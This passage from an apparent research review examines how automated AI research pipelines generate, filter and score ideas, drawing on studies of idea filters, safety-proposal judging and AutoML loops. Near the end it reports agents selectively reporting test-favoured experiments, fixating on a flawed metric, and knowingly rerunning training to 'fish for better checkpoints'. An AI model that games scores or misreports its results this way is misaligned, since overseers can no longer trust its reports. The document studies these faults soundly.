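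People may narrow the choice further. In the same study, 6,749 scientists took part in a survey about hypotheses that models had generated from the scientists' own papers, and 5,259 gave usable ratings. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work. Each extra point for probability, on a nine-point scale, was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.12 points for each extra point of novelty.

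Null results matter because they save other people from repeating work that fails. The hypothetical company with the sycophantic chatbot tested eight versions and kept three. The five failures might be useful to another company, but only if somebody reports them, and a single failed run is weak evidence that a method never works. Showing that an effect is absent takes an experiment planned from the start to be large enough to rule out any effect worth having. An agent that almost never predicts that an effect will be absent will seldom propose such an experiment.

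How far this applies to machine learning is uncertain. Bao and colleagues left out arXiv, the main preprint site for computer science, partly because its papers rarely test hypotheses in the traditional sense. People also propose null hypotheses very rarely, so pipelines would worsen an existing shortage. A wider change may be under way in medicine and social science, where the share of abstracts without any null statement had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Bao and colleagues can't say whether AI caused the rise. To test whether AI editing removes null statements, they had a model polish 100,000 older abstracts, and the share without one stayed the same.

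None of these experiments measured how often agents propose replications, which repeat a study to check its result, but their instructions practically forbid them. Agent Laboratory's instructions called for an idea "unlike anything seen before", and Bao and colleagues' prompt ruled out hypotheses that had already appeared in the literature. A replication has neither a new question nor a new method. Replication otherwise suits agents well, because the original paper describes what to do and gives a number to compare with. If pipelines neglect it, the likely cause is that nobody asks for it, and a different prompt could fix that. Null hypotheses may need more than a prompt, since an agent also has to recognise which absence of an effect would surprise people.

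### Why developers might want more varied ideas

Developers have a commercial reason to broaden their agents' ideas if variety makes the agents more successful. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, tested whether it does on MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. An agent writes and runs programs for each contest and earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants.

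Audran-Reiss and colleagues looked at the first few ideas in each of 11,000 attempts, up to five per attempt, and recorded which type of model the agent planned to train. They measured diversity by Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the share of ideas that use type k. H is 0 if every idea uses the same type, and 2 if the ideas are split evenly among four types. Agents with higher entropy won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57. But the models behind the agents fell into two groups, one both stronger and more varied than the other, so the correlation could reflect general ability.

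To test whether variety improves results, Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran two agent designs on the same model, DeepSeek R1, and changed only the prompt. The normal prompt encouraged variety, and the altered one asked for similar ideas. On 22 contests, with ten repeats of each, the altered prompt reduced the share of attempts that won a medal from 45.5% to 38.6% for one design and from 47.0% to 38.6% for the other. About half of the fall came from two contests in which the low-variety agents repeatedly tried to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. Variety helped there because an agent that couldn't get one approach to work had others to try. That benefit should shrink as agents get better at coding, but the team expects variety to become more important for exploring possible solutions.

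Results on another benchmark are mixed. *FML-bench* (2025) found that among agents using the same underlying model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. *FML-bench* (2026), which compared six agents on 18 tasks under more controlled conditions, found no significant link between the diversity of solutions and final performance. Broad search tended to work better when improvements were hard to find, while building on the best solution so far was more effective when they were plentiful.

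When a benchmark rewards variety, it rewards variety of methods, because the benchmark fixes the question. For example, the task in one MLE-bench contest is to write a program that detects toxic comments. An agent might win a medal with decision trees or a neural network, but it can't win one by asking whether the people who labelled the comments agreed about what "toxic" means. Competition on such benchmarks therefore gives developers little reason to broaden the questions their agents ask.

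Developers could still train models to propose a wider range of research. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained a small model to be more creative, and its score for the range of research paradigms in its proposals rose from 0.738 to 0.943. The score for the range of contribution types rose less, from 0.370 to 0.425, and neither score measures whether the research questions are new.

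An easier remedy is to change what the agents start from. The chatbot company could add seed papers on why people give in to social pressure, and ask for a few replications and null hypotheses in every batch of 200 proposals. Those proposals would then have to pass the idea filter.

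## How ideas are filtered before any experiment is run

Experiments take more time and computing than generating ideas, so automated pipelines filter proposals before running any. The simplest filter is a language model told to rate each proposal for qualities such as novelty or excitement. These ratings are a weak guide, because an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail. Language models also tend to approve too many proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions that reviewers had already scored for soundness. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes the models' bias toward approval as strong, and a filter that approves nearly everything saves little computing.

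Some developers train filters on the record of past research: which methods scored higher on benchmarks, which papers drew more citations, or which submissions reviewers accepted. A filter learns only from the work in its record, so the choice of record affects which kinds of research it can identify as good.

Leading companies do not seem to have let agents make these choices. A METR risk assessment that Kanke cites examined agents inside four of these companies and found no sign that research priorities or budgets depended on the agents' decisions.

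### Filters trained on benchmark results

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) presents a filter trained to predict which of two ideas would score higher on a given benchmark. The data came from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published methods by their benchmark scores. The researchers collected every language-processing leaderboard with at least two entries and traced each entry to the paper that introduced the method. A model then described each method, leaving out its name, date and results.

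Mule and colleagues paired methods from the same leaderboard whose scores differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations, which left out near ties. This gave 11,488 pairs from 724 leaderboards. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right idea when the pair was shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

A small model with 8 billion parameters scored 20% before training. After training, it scored 77.1% on 869 pairs of ideas that were not in its training data, while GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%. The small model's score fell to 71% on the pairs with the closest scores. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. So even among ideas with a benchmark score, much of the filter's accuracy was specific to the field it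 was trained on.

The training data can include an idea only if it is a method that somebody has run on a public benchmark, and somebody has run a different method on the same benchmark. This excludes papers that explain a model's behaviour or work out what "deception" should mean for a machine, because they report no comparable number. It also excludes the first method on a new benchmark, because there is no other result to compare it with.

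Proposal 141 is a question about why the hypothetical company's chatbot gives in to users, not a method. If the company used this filter anyway, the filter's output would have to be a guess about how much an explanation would raise a benchmark score.

The filter may also put older approaches at a disadvantage, including proposals to revisit abandoned techniques. Nearly all the trained versions favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, probably because newer methods usually win on those pairs. One version's explanations for its choices included a claim that an idea was "more recent" when neither description gave a date. Mule and colleagues have not yet shown how much the filter would improve the choice of experiments in a working pipeline.

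### Filters trained on citations

Citations cover more kinds of research than leaderboards do, since a paper can attract them without reporting a score. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with high potential impact, and they measure impact by citations. Their method has three stages:

1. **Collecting pairs.** From 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, they built 696,758 pairs. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period, and one has significantly more citations.
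2. **Training a judge.** A language model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and predicts which paper has more citations. Reinforcement learning rewards it when it is right.
3. **Training an idea generator.** A second model reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every idea with every other, and the generator's reward for each idea is the share of comparisons it wins.

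With G ideas in a group, the reward for idea i is

rᵢ = (1 / (G − 1)) Σ s(i, j)

where the sum runs over the other ideas j, and s(i, j) is 1 if the judge prefers i to j and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats two of three rivals earns 2/3. In this design the filter also shapes what the generator learns to propose, so any bias in the judge reaches the pipeline's ideas before filtering begins.

The larger judge, with 30 billion parameters, judged 80.6% of 728 test pairs correctly, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A later and smaller version, *SciJudge-4B-2605*, averaged 77.3%, up from 58.1% before training. Its accuracy was highest in mathematics (82.8%) and lowest in physics (74.1%). The small trained idea generator beat its untrained version in 76.5% of comparisons, and the large one did so in 81.5%. These comparisons judged written proposals, so they don't establish that the ideas would earn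 more citations.

Matching papers by field and year removes a direct penalty on fields with few citations, because a mathematics paper is compared only with other mathematics papers of similar age. Without matching, the judge could score well by learning that machine-learning papers get more citations than pure mathematics papers, and it would then mark down every mathematical idea.

Even within a field, citation counts favour growing topics. Suppose every paper on a topic cites ten of the previous year's papers on the same topic. If the topic produces 100 papers every year, each paper receives ten citations on average in the following year. If output has just doubled from 50 papers to 100, the earlier papers average 20 citations each. If it has halved from 200 to 100, they average five. In this example, a small topic with steady output isn't at a disadvantage, but a shrinking one is, however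 good its papers are. A judge that can recognise a paper's topic from its abstract can learn from citation counts to prefer growing topics.

The judge is also biased against work that takes years to find readers, because Tong and colleagues define impact as all the citations a paper will ever receive but have to train on those it has received so far. Work that later papers build on, such as a method or a dataset, also tends to get more citations than a negative result that persuades people to stop pursuing an idea. Because every training pair comes from within one field, the judge isn't trained to decide whether a month of work would be better spent on theory or on experiments.

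One of the judge's published answers fits the concern about topics. The judge compared a paper on an optimisation algorithm with one on generating training data, and correctly predicted more citations for the first. Its reasons included citation momentum and the more "enduring nature" of optimisation algorithms in a fast-moving field, both of which would apply to almost any paper on that topic.

*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the citation judge on pairs of papers that appeared within three months of each other and were so similar in content that their topics must have been close. The judge was right on only 60.6% of these pairs, so part of its earlier success may have come from recognising popular topics. But the test also used newer papers and replaced their abstracts with standardised summaries, either of which could have lowered the score.

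### Do language models favour famous papers?

The agents that write the proposals may also prefer highly cited work. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises large experiments in which language models generated reference lists. The models strongly favoured highly cited papers, prestigious venues and shorter titles, amplifying a bias that human authors also have. In other experiments it describes, models recommended incremental research more than disruptive research. Biases of gender, ethnicity and country were weaker than in human citations, or slightly reversed.

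The experiments above found that models prefer recent papers, whereas *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT favoured older publications from renowned journals. The experiments and the earlier study both found that models prefer highly cited papers.

Newer models with access to a collection of papers may be less biased toward famous ones. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from a 2025 snapshot of the literature, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. A model's proposals, taken together, could cite as diversely as a human research community. A reference list written largely from memory probably favors famous papers more, because they appear so often in training text.

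If an agent starts from famous papers and a citation-trained filter then ranks its ideas, the pipeline applies much the same preference twice. A little-cited paper on why people give in to social pressure might never reach the chatbot company's agents. Even if it did, a filter trained on which topics attract citations would then rank any proposal based on it.

### Peer review, mixed signals and rubrics

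Peer review can reward a careful explanation that few people will cite. Xin and colleagues built a benchmark from reviews, citations and expert opinions. For the review part, they paired accepted and rejected submissions from the same conference and research area whose average review scores differed by at least half a point. Tong and colleagues had reported that the judge they trained on citations generalised to peer-review scores, but it got only 51.6% of these pairs right, where guessing would get 50%.

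Xin and colleagues then trained their own filter on 19,670 pairs of ideas drawn from reviews, citations and artificial examples, such as an idea paired with a deliberately weakened version. It got 67.8% of the review pairs and 72.4% of the citation pairs right. Its choices also matched those of experts in at least 98% of 50 comparisons between human ideas and AI ones. That last figure may overstate how well the filter judges ideas, because its training data included human ideas paired with AI ideas, and it may partly have learned to recognise which idea a person wrote.

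Mixing signals makes a filter less dependent on the faults of any one of them, but the reviews and citations both come from finished, written-up research, so neither covers directions that nobody has pursued. The format adds another constraint, because Xin and colleagues reduce every idea to a title, a question, its motivation, a method and an experiment plan, and the plan must include concrete tasks or datasets, metrics and baselines (existing methods to compare against). Someone proposing to work out what "deception" should mean for a machine would have little to put in such a plan.

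*AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 100 tasks in which an AI system must propose research within a fixed budget, including 200 hours of GPU time and eight weeks. A model scores each proposal against a rubric, from 1 to 5 on twelve dimensions, four each for validity, novelty and feasibility. A good score requires, among other things, a bounded question, an outcome that could prove the claim wrong, and metrics that can isolate the claimed effect.

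Explanatory work would do better under this rubric than under a benchmark forecast, because one of the novelty scores rewards insight into a mechanism or cause. Proposal 141 might do well if it named a decisive observation, such as whether the chatbot still rates its first answer as more likely after conceding. Conceptual work would do poorly, because a proposal that scored 1 instead of 5 on both testability and verification would lose 0.67 points from its overall average, and raising its insight score from 3 to 5 would recover only 0.17.

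The evidence that this scoring matches human judgement is limited. On 600 conference papers, the model's scores for the novelty of the problem and the method were within one point of scores derived from reviewers' comments 94% to 97% of the time. But both sets of scores averaged close to 3, and a judge that always answered 3 would be within one point of every paper scored from 2 to 4. The same model had also turned the reviewers' comments into scores. Zhou and colleagues had no human scores to check validity and feasibility against.

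### How well models judge safety proposals

AI safety research often has neither benchmark results nor a long citation record to learn from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An AI system based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

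Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside their discussion pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that a researcher felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only these confident judgements, and only where the two scores were at least two points apart. They estimate that an experienced researcher would judge 77% of the remaining 92 pairs of proposals correctly.

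The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of the pairs, narrowly above chance. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none was distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 did better with more reasoning, up from 48% at its lowest effort setting, but no other model improved consistently with effort. Later models, such as Claude Opus 5, did not do better than Fable 5.

When two proposals answered the same research question, models made some errors because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, though the test covered only 18 pairs. An idea filter with this fault would treat a proposal that replaces the assigned question with a better one as a bad answer.

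The human preferences are also an imperfect standard. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, about six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The test measures agreement with fairly quick expert judgement, and nobody knows which projects would have turned out well.

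### Benchmark forecasts and safety judgements compared

| What the model must predict | Guessing | Best model without special training | Best trained filter | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which method scores higher on a language benchmark (Mule and colleagues) | 25% | 61.1% | 77.1% | – |
| Which submission a conference accepted (Xin and colleagues) | 50% | 62.8% | 67.8% | – |
| Which of two similar papers drew more citations (Xin and colleagues) | 50% | 58.8% | 72.4% | – |
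| Which safety proposal researchers preferred (Baig and colleagues) | 50% | 60% | – | 77% |

GPT-5's 61.1% on benchmark results comes from a much stricter test than Fable 5's 60% on safety proposals. In the stricter test, Mule and colleagues count a pair as a failure if the model picks a different idea when the order is swapped, even though one of its two answers is then correct. If each order counted separately, GPT-5 would score between 61% and 81%. The trained filter, which gave consistent answers on more than 85% of pairs, would score between 77% and 85%.

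Models therefore seem better at forecasting benchmark results than at judging safety proposals, but the tests differ in other ways. The benchmark pairs came from published papers, and the models may have seen some of the results in training. One AI system wrote all the safety proposals, which may make them more alike and harder to rank. With 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten points. Benchmark results are also measured, whereas even the human experts would miss about a quarter of the answers on the safety test.

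The tests also differ in how much expert time their labels require. At the rates Baig and colleagues describe, scoring and discussion took about 90 hours of expert time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark. Mule and colleagues got more than 11,000 pairs from existing leaderboards, though they checked the test pairs by hand. Developers can therefore train a filter for scored work with little expert time and retrain it as new results arrive, while a filter for safety proposals needs a steady supply of experts. If accuracy improves faster for scored ideas, the filter's predictions about unscored ideas will be less reliable, and even a fair filter with a high bar will pass few of them.

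Work outside machine learning also suggests that choosing a question is harder for models than planning a study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### What happens when the rejected ideas run too

A pipeline normally doesn't test the ideas it rejects, so no one finds out what they would have shown. Kanke avoided this problem by attempting every proposed experiment. Six models, working alone or as a team, read seven recent language-processing papers and proposed sets of five small experiments for each. Before any experiment ran, the proposing agent set a threshold that each result would have to pass, estimated the chance of passing, and ranked the five. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, with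 at most 45 minutes on one GPU for each, and three AI auditors judged the results.

The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. An agent's top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals.

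Some experiments went beyond the original paper in ways few researchers would have thought of. These were sound, valuable and new at least as often as the rest, but their results passed the threshold less often. A filter that ranks ideas by their chance of success would therefore tend to reject them, even though a failed prediction can be just as informative as a successful one.

Whether a result passes also depends on the threshold the agent sets. In one case, four sets of proposals tested the same claim, and reviewers judged that all four results supported it. The three with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed, and the one with a threshold of 8 points did not. If developers trained a filter on such outcomes, agents could do well by making safe predictions.

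A filter can also only select from the ideas it is given. About 66% of the proposed experiments built on the original paper and 24% checked one of its claims, so agents do propose checks when they have a paper's full text and code. Only about 3% reran, varied or explained the paper's findings, and 5% opened a new direction. All of these results depend on AI judgement, because the auditors and reviewers were three models, two of which were also among the six that proposed experiments.

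In *IdeaTaste*, experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, and they gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. *IdeaTaste* interprets this as a sign of weak directions more than of missed opportunities. If that is right, a filter that favours familiar ideas loses little by rejecting unfamiliar ones. But the experts judged the proposals before anyone had tested them, and they may share their community's blind spots.

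A company could check its filter by running a few randomly chosen rejected proposals in each round. For scored work, the company could tell directly from the results how often the filter discards good ideas. For a proposal like 141, it would also need a researcher with time to read the result and judge whether it had explained anything.

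## How scored experiment loops narrow the search, from AutoML to research agents

Proposals that pass the idea filter enter a loop in which an agent runs an experiment, a program scores it, and the score determines what to try next. Machine-learning researchers built such loops before language models could write useful code. Their field, AutoML, offers the longest record of what happens when software does the searching.

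### Searching a fixed menu of designs

The branch of AutoML closest to research is neural architecture search, in which software designs neural networks. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides such a system into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the software may choose from. The search method determines which designs to try, and the evaluation method estimates how good each one is, usually by training it and testing it on data not used in training.

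One AutoML search space contains designs for a small component, or cell, of a network that predicts the next word in a text. A cell has eight nodes, and each node applies one of four simple operations. If every node takes its input from one earlier point in the cell, there are 8! × 4⁸, or about 2.6 billion, possible cells. But they are all designed for the same task, and people chose the data, the training method and the score before the search began.

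The simplest way to search such a space is to pick designs at random and stop training the weak ones early. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Draw 64 designs at random, train each for one hour, and keep the best 16.
2. Train those until each has had four hours, and keep the best four.
3. Train those until each has had 16 hours, and keep the best one.
4. Train the winner until it has had 64 hours.

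This takes 208 GPU-hours, whereas training all 64 designs for 64 hours each would take 4,096. But after an hour it drops the designs that have learned slowly, including any that would have ended up best.

Li and Talwalkar compared random search with ENAS, a leading method that trained a second neural network to propose designs. On a standard image-recognition test, random search had an error of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS. On next-word prediction, random search had a perplexity of 56.4 and ENAS had 56.3 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). DARTS, a newer method, still did better than random search, but by less than earlier comparisons had suggested.

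Random search picks its candidates blindly, so its success suggests that much of the performance came from the human-designed search space. The designers had filled that space with parts they expected to be useful, so even random choices could produce a good combination.

The field paid less attention to why its methods worked. Many papers added several complications at once, often without ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 papers that had introduced new search methods at leading conferences since 2018. None came with everything needed to reproduce its results exactly, but neither this omission nor the missing ablation studies lowered a method's score.

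### Adding fairness as a second score

These searches mostly optimised accuracy, and researchers added other goals once they could measure them. Pipeline size was easy to count, and *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) describes a 2016 system, TPOT, that already balanced it against performance. Fairness came later. *Fair and Green Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) describes the idea of treating fairness as another search metric as recent, and its examples of searches with a fairness constraint date from 2020 and 2021.

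There are two ways to do this. Suppose a bank wants a model that decides on loans, and measures unfairness by the gap between two groups' approval rates. A search finds three models:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 12 points |
| B | 90% | 4 points |
| C | 89% | 6 points |

In constrained optimisation, the bank sets a limit on the gap, say 5 points, and the search returns the most accurate model within it, which is B. In multi-objective optimisation, the search discards C, because B is more accurate and has a smaller gap, and leaves the bank to choose between A and B.

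Automated search can optimize for goals other than accuracy. *Can Fairness be Automated?* reports a search that found face-recognition models with better scores on several fairness metrics. But someone must first turn the goal into a formula. In lending, for example, the search won't reveal that equal approval rates are the wrong target, or that the bank's records misrepresent one of the groups.

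Interpretability is harder to include in a scored search than energy efficiency, though *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework for Complex Fairness Objective Landscapes* (2024) names both as possible goals. Energy has a natural unit, but a search would need a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of parts in a model. A model with few parts can still be one that nobody understands, so the search could improve the proxy without making models more interpretable.

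### Agents that rewrite the code

Research agents can write new code instead of choosing from a fixed set of options. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (January 2024) and AlphaEvolve (June 2025), language models write and improve programs. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a 630-line script that lets a model rewrite a small language model's training code, run it for five minutes on one GPU, and keep the change if the score improves.

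A person gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores other programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop. The system picks earlier programs from a database, has language models modify them, and runs and scores the results. It then adds the correct programs with the highest scores to the database. AlphaEvolve also preserves some variety, for example in the programs' length and complexity, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

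Almost any algorithm can be written as a program, so this search space is far larger than a menu of cells. The search still needs an evaluator, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states the limit as "science domain ⊆ domains with evaluators", meaning that such systems can work only on subjects where an evaluator exists.

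The same limit is visible in the mathematics of newer agents. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, define automated research as the problem of choosing ideas x₁, …, xₙ so as to

maximise the largest v(g(xᵢ)), subject to Σ c(xᵢ) ≤ N

Here g turns an idea into a working program, v is a fixed verifier that scores the program, c is the cost of building and testing it, and N is the budget. An agent can choose any idea, but the idea's value is just the score v assigns to its program. There is no such verifier for Proposal 141, the question of why the hypothetical company's chatbot gives in to users.

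Writing an evaluator can be a research project in itself. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. The experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. So people still did unscored work, but it supported a scored search.

In *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran autoresearch for twelve weeks on two parts of Amazon's book-recommendation system. In one, engineers had spent four weeks tuning a program that predicts which book a customer will buy next. An agent that could change only settings and network design reached 0.98 times the engineers' score. A single agent that could rewrite all the code reached 1.10 times. With a second agent to fix bugs, the figure was 1.45, and with a third to suggest new directions, it was 1.82, or 1.63 averaged over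 several test dates. These stages came one after another, so part of the gain may reflect more attempts. If the comparison is roughly right, the larger search space helped less than the other agents' oversight did.

### Where simple loops stall

An agent that can write any program may still try only small changes. The six agents in *FML-bench* all ran GPT-5.4 and had 100 steps per task to improve an existing program. One of them, Autoresearch, makes one change at a time and discards any that doesn't raise the score. Another, The AI Scientist-v2, explores a tree of alternatives. These two agents had almost identical average improvements, 0.192 and 0.193, on a scale where 1 is the full distance between the worst and best possible scores.

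Autoresearch's rank varied by task, which the averages don't show. It ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped but sixth on tasks where they rarely did, because it discards any idea that needs a second change before it improves the score. On one image-learning task, it gained 0.003 while The AI Scientist-v2 gained 0.113.

*FML-bench* then introduces an agent that begins like autoresearch but explores several branches when its score stops rising. It averaged 0.208. The advantage is small, and the researchers sorted the tasks into the two groups only after seeing the results, but it suggests that a simple change to the agent can fix some of the stalling. Consistent with this, Choi and colleagues show mathematically that covering many ideas becomes more valuable when only a few of the plausible ones are good. Both approaches broaden the search for methods without changing how results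 are scored.

Selecting agents by score also favours those that find quick gains. In *FML-bench*, how early an agent improved was the strongest predictor of where it finished, with a rank correlation of 0.78, though part of that correlation arises because the two measures overlap. A developer who compares agents over 100 steps will tend to pick one that improves early, regardless of how it would do over 1,000.

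Agents sometimes think of a bigger idea but don't try it. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes two models' attempts to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. They cut the time by about 23%, mostly by shortening a training schedule that had been too long. Both models considered training on smaller images at first, but neither tried it, although that idea helped Anthropic's Fable model set a record elsewhere. Karpathy, quoted in *an apple picking model for ai r and d*, similarly said that autoresearch's improvements were real but "not novel, ground-breaking 'research' (yet)".

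The newest models are much better at choosing scored experiments than this might suggest. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a model or a human expert designs experiments for one of eight AI research problems, with up to 40 GPU-hours, and the same separate agent writes everyone's code. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it reached the same scores with less than half the compute. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores, regardless of compute, had doubled only every 14.6 months. Every problem had a continuous score, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback, so the results show that skill at picking experiments is improving fast where a loop already works well.

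### Agents that never question their metric

A loop can also succeed at the wrong thing. In the second Amazon system, the agent had to sort millions of books into groups, each divided into smaller groups. It maximised a measure of how similar the books within a group were:

coherence = 0.5 L₁ + 0.3 L₂ + 0.2 L₃

L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the average similarities at the first three levels of division. The agent found that it could raise average similarity by allowing many more groups. At the deeper levels, groups shrank to single books, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing.

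Chandran and colleagues restricted the depth of the hierarchy and added two more measures, for the purity of genres and the typical size of a group. This put the multi-objective reply into practice, but it helped only in part. In more than 150 experiments over 15 runs, the agent never met all three targets at once. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the goals conflict, and a person then designed a further processing step outside the model. The agent had produced useful evidence of the conflict but never checked whether the targets were feasible or the measure was right, a pattern Chandran and colleagues call metric fixation.

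Some of this was by design. The agent could read the evaluator's output but not change the evaluator's code, which is a sensible protection against cheating. As a result, we can't tell from this experience how an agent would behave if its job included criticising the metric.

The other Amazon system is a counterexample. The engineers' program covered only about 17% of the catalogue, because it relied on records of which books customers buy together and most books had none. During an experiment on something else, an agent noticed the gap and built a fallback that used the books' text, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this, and coverage was not part of the score, but the agent happened to have read statistics on it. Without those statistics, Chandran and colleagues think, the agent would have kept improving results for the same 17% indefinitely. An agent can evidently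 act on a problem outside its metric if something draws its attention there.

Changing direction usually required intervention from outside the loop. In the book-prediction system, the third agent stepped in when the score had risen by less than 8% over five attempts. Its most useful advice was that the problem was the input data, not the model, and the score then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three attempts. In the grouping system, people made the equivalent changes. Software can therefore do some of the redirecting, but the third agent responded to a stalled score, so it would not step in if the score rose steadily while measuring the wrong thing.

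### Choosing tests and reporting results

Systems that carry out whole projects often choose their own benchmarks and decide which experiments to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 make these choices. The researchers invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in the systems' training data.

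In one experiment, each system chose four of 20 datasets to test its method on. The datasets had meaningless names and came in random order, but each was listed with the best previous score, which was higher for the easier ones. The systems tended to pick datasets with high previous scores or the first few on the list. They did not seem to pick ones that suited their own methods, so this was probably not an attempt to make their results look good. Still, a pipeline that tends to choose datasets on which earlier methods did well will spend less time on the problems those methods couldn't solve.

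The systems' choice of metric was similarly arbitrary. It could depend on the order in which the instructions mentioned the metrics, and sometimes a system replaced the requested metric with another. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems reported only flattering metrics.

Selective reporting was more serious. Researchers normally keep a test set aside for a final check. Both systems had access to test results while choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test even if earlier results were weak. Suppose an agent tries 20 useless changes, and random variation gives each test score a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 will look almost 1.9 points better than the original method. A report on that one alone would describe an improvement that doesn't exist.

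Such faults are rarely visible in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Both systems predate the current generation of models, but a better model wouldn't necessarily remove the fault, because it comes from how the developers built the selection step.

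### Research questions without a score

The two case studies by Kirgis and colleagues show how agents behave when no score measures their progress. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a certain kind of model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Researchers who had written papers on these questions thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But both agents then gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours.

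The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration. It tested one of three methods, saw some positive results and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it began writing a paper arguing that no such method could work. Both agents had relied on small tests that used hand-picked examples or artificial changes to the data and were too weak to rule anything out.

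The agents could get feedback on their drafts from automated reviewers, including a copy of the same model. That copy never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, one of the human graders, observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

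These agents ended up with negative results, although models in the hypothesis experiments almost never predicted one. The two findings are consistent because the agents turned to negative results only after their first ideas had failed small tests. The assignment required a paper, with no option to report that six days had not been enough. The agents had not set out to show that an effect was absent, with an experiment large enough to do so.

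A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, went wrong in a similar way. This agent spent its entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on switching between hypotheses, leaving little to test the one it chose. It did find and use a dataset with a real-world shift, whereas the first agent had mostly added artificial shifts to real datasets.

InnovationEval, from the research organisation Epoch AI, still scores models' results but doesn't give them a known method to follow. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Their techniques were compared with one invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but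 its technique made training much slower. At equal training time it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

Both agents then repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the logs show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their unscored projects. The samples are tiny, but one would expect this difference if a score gives a struggling agent something to exploit.

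### Is it inability or neglect?

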